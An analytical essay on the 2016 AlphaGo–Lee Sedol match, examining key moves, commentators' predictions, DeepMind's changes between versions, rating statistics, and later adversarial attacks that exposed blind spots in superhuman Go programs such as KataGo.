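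Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that Lee had probably chosen an unusual opening to take AlphaGo outside its database. AlphaGo had no such database, and Lee got into trouble in a position he didn't know well. He mostly recovered, but AlphaGo's invasion at move 102 took him by surprise. The journal also quoted Cho Hanseung, another 9-dan professional, as saying after the game that AlphaGo was "much stronger than before, when it played against Fan Hui".

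The third game was a harder test of AlphaGo's fighting. Lee built a large framework and attacked the white stones that invaded it, but they survived and destroyed much of the framework. He then started a complicated ko at move 131. AlphaGo handled it well, and at move 148 it could safely play elsewhere while the ko was still going on. This supports Kim, who had counted ko among AlphaGo's strengths, over Younggil An, who had expected big kos to cause it trouble. It is also evidence against Petr Baudiš's suspicion that AlphaGo would collapse in a complicated fight, at least as a general rule.

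Redmond saw a clear change in the openings too. He had found AlphaGo's play against Fan "too orthodox, and too simple" for Black, given White's compensation points. In the second game in March, AlphaGo had Black again but played fast, unconventional moves that put Lee under pressure from the start.

### Move 37

The best-known of these moves was the 37th, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Professionals rarely do this because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth line.

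According to Redmond, one of DeepMind's programmers checked the files afterwards and found that AlphaGo had given the shoulder hit a probability of about one in ten thousand. The search therefore chose a move that the policy network had almost ruled out. If the March version used the October exploration bonus, and that bonus alone determined which moves the search tried, it would have tried the shoulder hit after about 4,000 visits to a usual move with a probability of 0.40. Hassabis said that AlphaGo evaluated 10,000 positions a second, so it had time for that many visits.

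This is strong evidence against Kim's complaint about standard patterns, at least for the March version. Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, identified two earlier moves in the same game that also broke with custom. At move 13 AlphaGo played at the top of the board, though professionals would first extend at the bottom. Move 15 was a peep (a threat to cut two stones apart), which players usually save until much later.

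Kim had criticized AlphaGo for playing forcing moves at the wrong time. The peep looks like a clear example, but Kierulf thought that AlphaGo made it work with moves 29 and 37, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. As for sente, Redmond thought that Lee had taken territory early and let AlphaGo have the initiative. A program that could not judge the value of sente would have had difficulty exploiting that.

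### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game from a position that many commentators thought was lost. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large area in the centre, and Lee needed to save his stones there. His move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed directly between two black ones. AlphaGo took its usual minute or so, answered on the wrong point, and let the white stones break out.

AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and did not fall sharply until about move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves, the kind Irpan had described in programs that estimate they are losing. It resigned after its estimate dropped below 20%.

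According to Hassabis, AlphaGo had given Lee's wedge a probability of less than one in 10,000, about the same as for its own move 37. The low probability hurt AlphaGo more this time because the wedge was its opponent's move, so its search had to find the move several turns in advance, with far fewer visits.

Uberdude suggested on the Life in 19x19 forum that AlphaGo had done almost no reading of the wedge before it was played because it hadn't expected the move, whereas it could reuse earlier analysis for an expected one. Another member, yoyoma, doubted that more time on move 79 would have helped, because AlphaGo still misjudged the position several moves later. They could both be right, since an extra minute of search might not have been enough to reveal the danger.

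Lee's wedge in game 4 probably shouldn't have worked. apetresc asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) what would have happened if Black had answered at L10, directly below the wedge, instead of at K10. Kim had already examined this on the American Go Association's channel and found nothing good for White. Solomon pointed out in the same thread that the wedge could still have been the best move available, even if a perfect answer existed. Lee said he had found no other move and was puzzled by the praise.

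Redmond also concluded, after a careful review, that the wedge did not work. Other professionals found the position difficult, and An said he had not seen L10 while watching. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supported the sceptics with a review by KataGo, a later and much stronger program, which gave Black a comfortable lead throughout the continuation.

AlphaGo's one loss does not fit Kim's list of faults very well, because it came from a failure of reading, which he had named as a strength. beSUCCESS reported that David Silver called such weaknesses holes in AlphaGo's knowledge and said they were "hard to find" from DeepMind's internal tests alone.

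### The dead stones in game 5

The fifth game best supports Kim's complaint about aji and timing. At move 48 AlphaGo, playing White, began a fight in the lower right corner that Redmond compared to its mistake in the fourth game. Its group there was dead after moves 58 and 59. Commentators thought AlphaGo had wasted ko threats and aji, and Hassabis said it had made a bad mistake. Redmond estimated the loss at only about five points.

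DeepMind later published AlphaGo's own estimates for the game, in commentaries that Fan Hui wrote with help from two 9-dan professionals. The commentaries came out in September (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). In *Game 5*, the commentary on the last game, Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) reported that the estimate had barely changed when the group died. It had been 56% at move 26 and was above 70% by move 68.

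The dead stones turned out to be useful, which is a plain example of aji. At move 60 AlphaGo attached a stone to Black's position in another corner. According to Fan, Black could have refuted this move earlier in the game, but not at this point, because White could now use a forcing move to bring the dead stones back to life.

AlphaGo may still have been wrong to let the group die. Fan called the choice foolish for anyone looking for the best move, and said that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to secure the win. AlphaGo's unchanged estimate is also weak evidence that the move was good, since its estimate had stayed high after its blunder in the fourth game. The match therefore doesn't settle Kim's criticism of AlphaGo's timing, though it offers some evidence for it.

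Kim's criticism of AlphaGo's whole-board play held up less well. Fan singled out White's move 40 in the same game, the kind of move Kim had thought AlphaGo could not find. It was a jump towards the centre that loosely connected groups on both sides of the board. It limited Black's prospects at the top and made White's stones on the left more valuable. Fan worked for DeepMind and admired AlphaGo, but his explanation can be checked on the board.

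Lee may also have reduced the damage from AlphaGo's mistake. At move 79 he made a group safe. Fan thought that nine times out of ten Lee would have extended into the centre instead, and suspected that he felt too comfortable after capturing the stones in the corner. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose to 84% by move 90, and Lee resigned when he was about 2.5 points behind.

### Kim's view during the match

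In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a discussion on LessWrong, a viewer of Kim's live commentary recalled that Kim had recognized sooner than Redmond that AlphaGo was winning, apparently in the first game. By the end of the fighting in the lower right corner, Kim was sure enough to guess that AlphaGo had given up about 1.5 points there because it would win anyway.

This explains slack moves better than ignorance does, and it could apply to some of those Kim had criticized in October. Another viewer quoted him as saying that AlphaGo played "like a god, a god of Go". A third dismissed this as the usual politeness of Go players, who praise opponents whatever they think. The recollection about who was winning is more informative because it concerns Kim's analysis of the position.

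Kim is not known to have withdrawn his January forecast or explained why it failed. He may have done so on air, since he talked for hours and viewers recorded only a few sentences. Lee revised his own prediction after the first game, putting his chances at 50%, according to RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion*. In *8 years later* (2024), Lee admitted that he had underestimated AlphaGo and had taken the invitation for a casual experiment that he would win easily.

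### What DeepMind changed after October

DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) is mainly about a later program, AlphaGo Zero. It describes the March version as similar to the October version in most ways but lists three differences.

The first was how DeepMind trained the value network. In October it had learned from games that the policy network played against itself without search. For March it learned from fast games played by the whole program, including search. These games were better played, so their results showed more accurately who was ahead in a position. DeepMind also repeated the process several times. A better value network made AlphaGo stronger, and the stronger program produced better games for training the next one.

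DeepMind also made the networks larger and trained them for longer. Each layer now calculated 256 values for every point on the board instead of 192. But the networks had no more layers, so the limit Coulom pointed out, a reach of about 13 lines, must have stayed roughly the same. AlphaGo's whole-board play improved anyway, which suggests that the limit was not the main cause of its October mistakes.

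The last change was to the hardware. The March version ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google had designed for neural networks, instead of the 176 graphics processors used in October. The new chips let AlphaGo evaluate positions faster during the search.

### The rating gap

The same paper gives the October version an Elo rating of 3,144 and the March version 3,739, a difference of 595 points. By the usual formula, the March version should score

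1 / (1 + 10^(−595/400)) ≈ 0.97

against the October one, or about 97 wins in 100 games. If that gap held against people as well, it would say a lot about the games Kim studied. Suppose the March version had an 80% chance of winning each game against Lee, in line with the 4–1 score. Its odds were then 4 to 1. A difference of 595 points changes the odds by a factor of about 31, so the October version would have had odds of 4/31, or about 0.13 to 1. That is roughly a 12% chance per game, and just over a 1% chance of winning a five-game match.

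However, games between related programs can exaggerate a gain. Both versions searched in much the same way and learned from much the same data. A new version that searches the same lines of play slightly deeper may beat the old one nearly every time, yet have a much smaller advantage over a human who plays differently. Elo ratings can't reflect this, because they rate each player with a single number.

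Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind included the results against Fan and Lee when calculating AlphaGo's ratings, which would otherwise have been unrealistically high. But those results came from only ten games against two people. If the real gain against humans was 300 points, about half the published figure, the same calculation would give the October version a 42% chance per game against Lee and about a 35% chance of winning the match. Lee would still have been the favourite, but by much less than Kim's talk of a handicap implied.

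### How much 4–1 proves

Five games are too few to measure the gap between AlphaGo and Lee precisely. If they had been evenly matched, AlphaGo would have won at least four games with a probability of

(5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 19%.

If Lee and AlphaGo had been evenly matched, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19% chance (6 in 32) of winning at least four of the five games. So the score alone can't rule out that Lee was as strong as the March version. After the last game, Lee told reporters that he did not feel AlphaGo was necessarily better than him.

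But the score is strong evidence against a big advantage for Lee. If AlphaGo had had only a 20% chance in each game, it would have won four or more with a probability of

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.7%.

Even with a 28% chance of winning each game, AlphaGo would win at least four of five games in only about one match in 40. Lee's prediction that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 is therefore very hard to defend as a fair estimate of the March version's strength.

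The probability that AlphaGo was stronger depends on what one believed before the match. When AlphaGo led 2–0, a member of the LessWrong discussion tried several starting assumptions. One was that, before the match, AlphaGo's chance of winning each game was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. On that assumption, Lee had a 5% chance of coming back to win the match. The same method applied to the final score gives about an 11% probability that Lee was the stronger player. Someone who started out as confident in Lee as Kim was would get a higher figure.

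The calculation also treats the games as independent, with the same chances in each. But Lee was learning about AlphaGo during the match and changing his strategy from game to game, and the pressure on him changed too.

### Later programs and their blind spots

AlphaGo's successors soon removed any doubt that programs could beat the best humans. Around the New Year of 2017, a new version called Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. In May it beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0. It won the first game by half a point, but the American Go E-Journal reported that Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on.

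During the Lee match, Hassabis said that DeepMind hoped to train a version without any human games. That version, AlphaGo Zero, later beat the March 2016 version 100–0. These results are weak evidence of how strong AlphaGo was during the match, since Master's rating was more than 1,100 points higher than the March version's. They do show that the program was near Lee's level only briefly.

Even much stronger programs can make mistakes that a human would see at once. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The new program did not play Go well in general. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. A strong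 human player learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training programs on positions of this kind, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers got past all three.

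A professional can therefore find real and even elementary mistakes in a program that would beat any human in an ordinary match. To win by exploiting such a weakness, a player has to know how to create the positions that expose it. The attackers in these experiments could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as many games as they needed, while Lee had five games against AlphaGo and found a weakness in the fourth.
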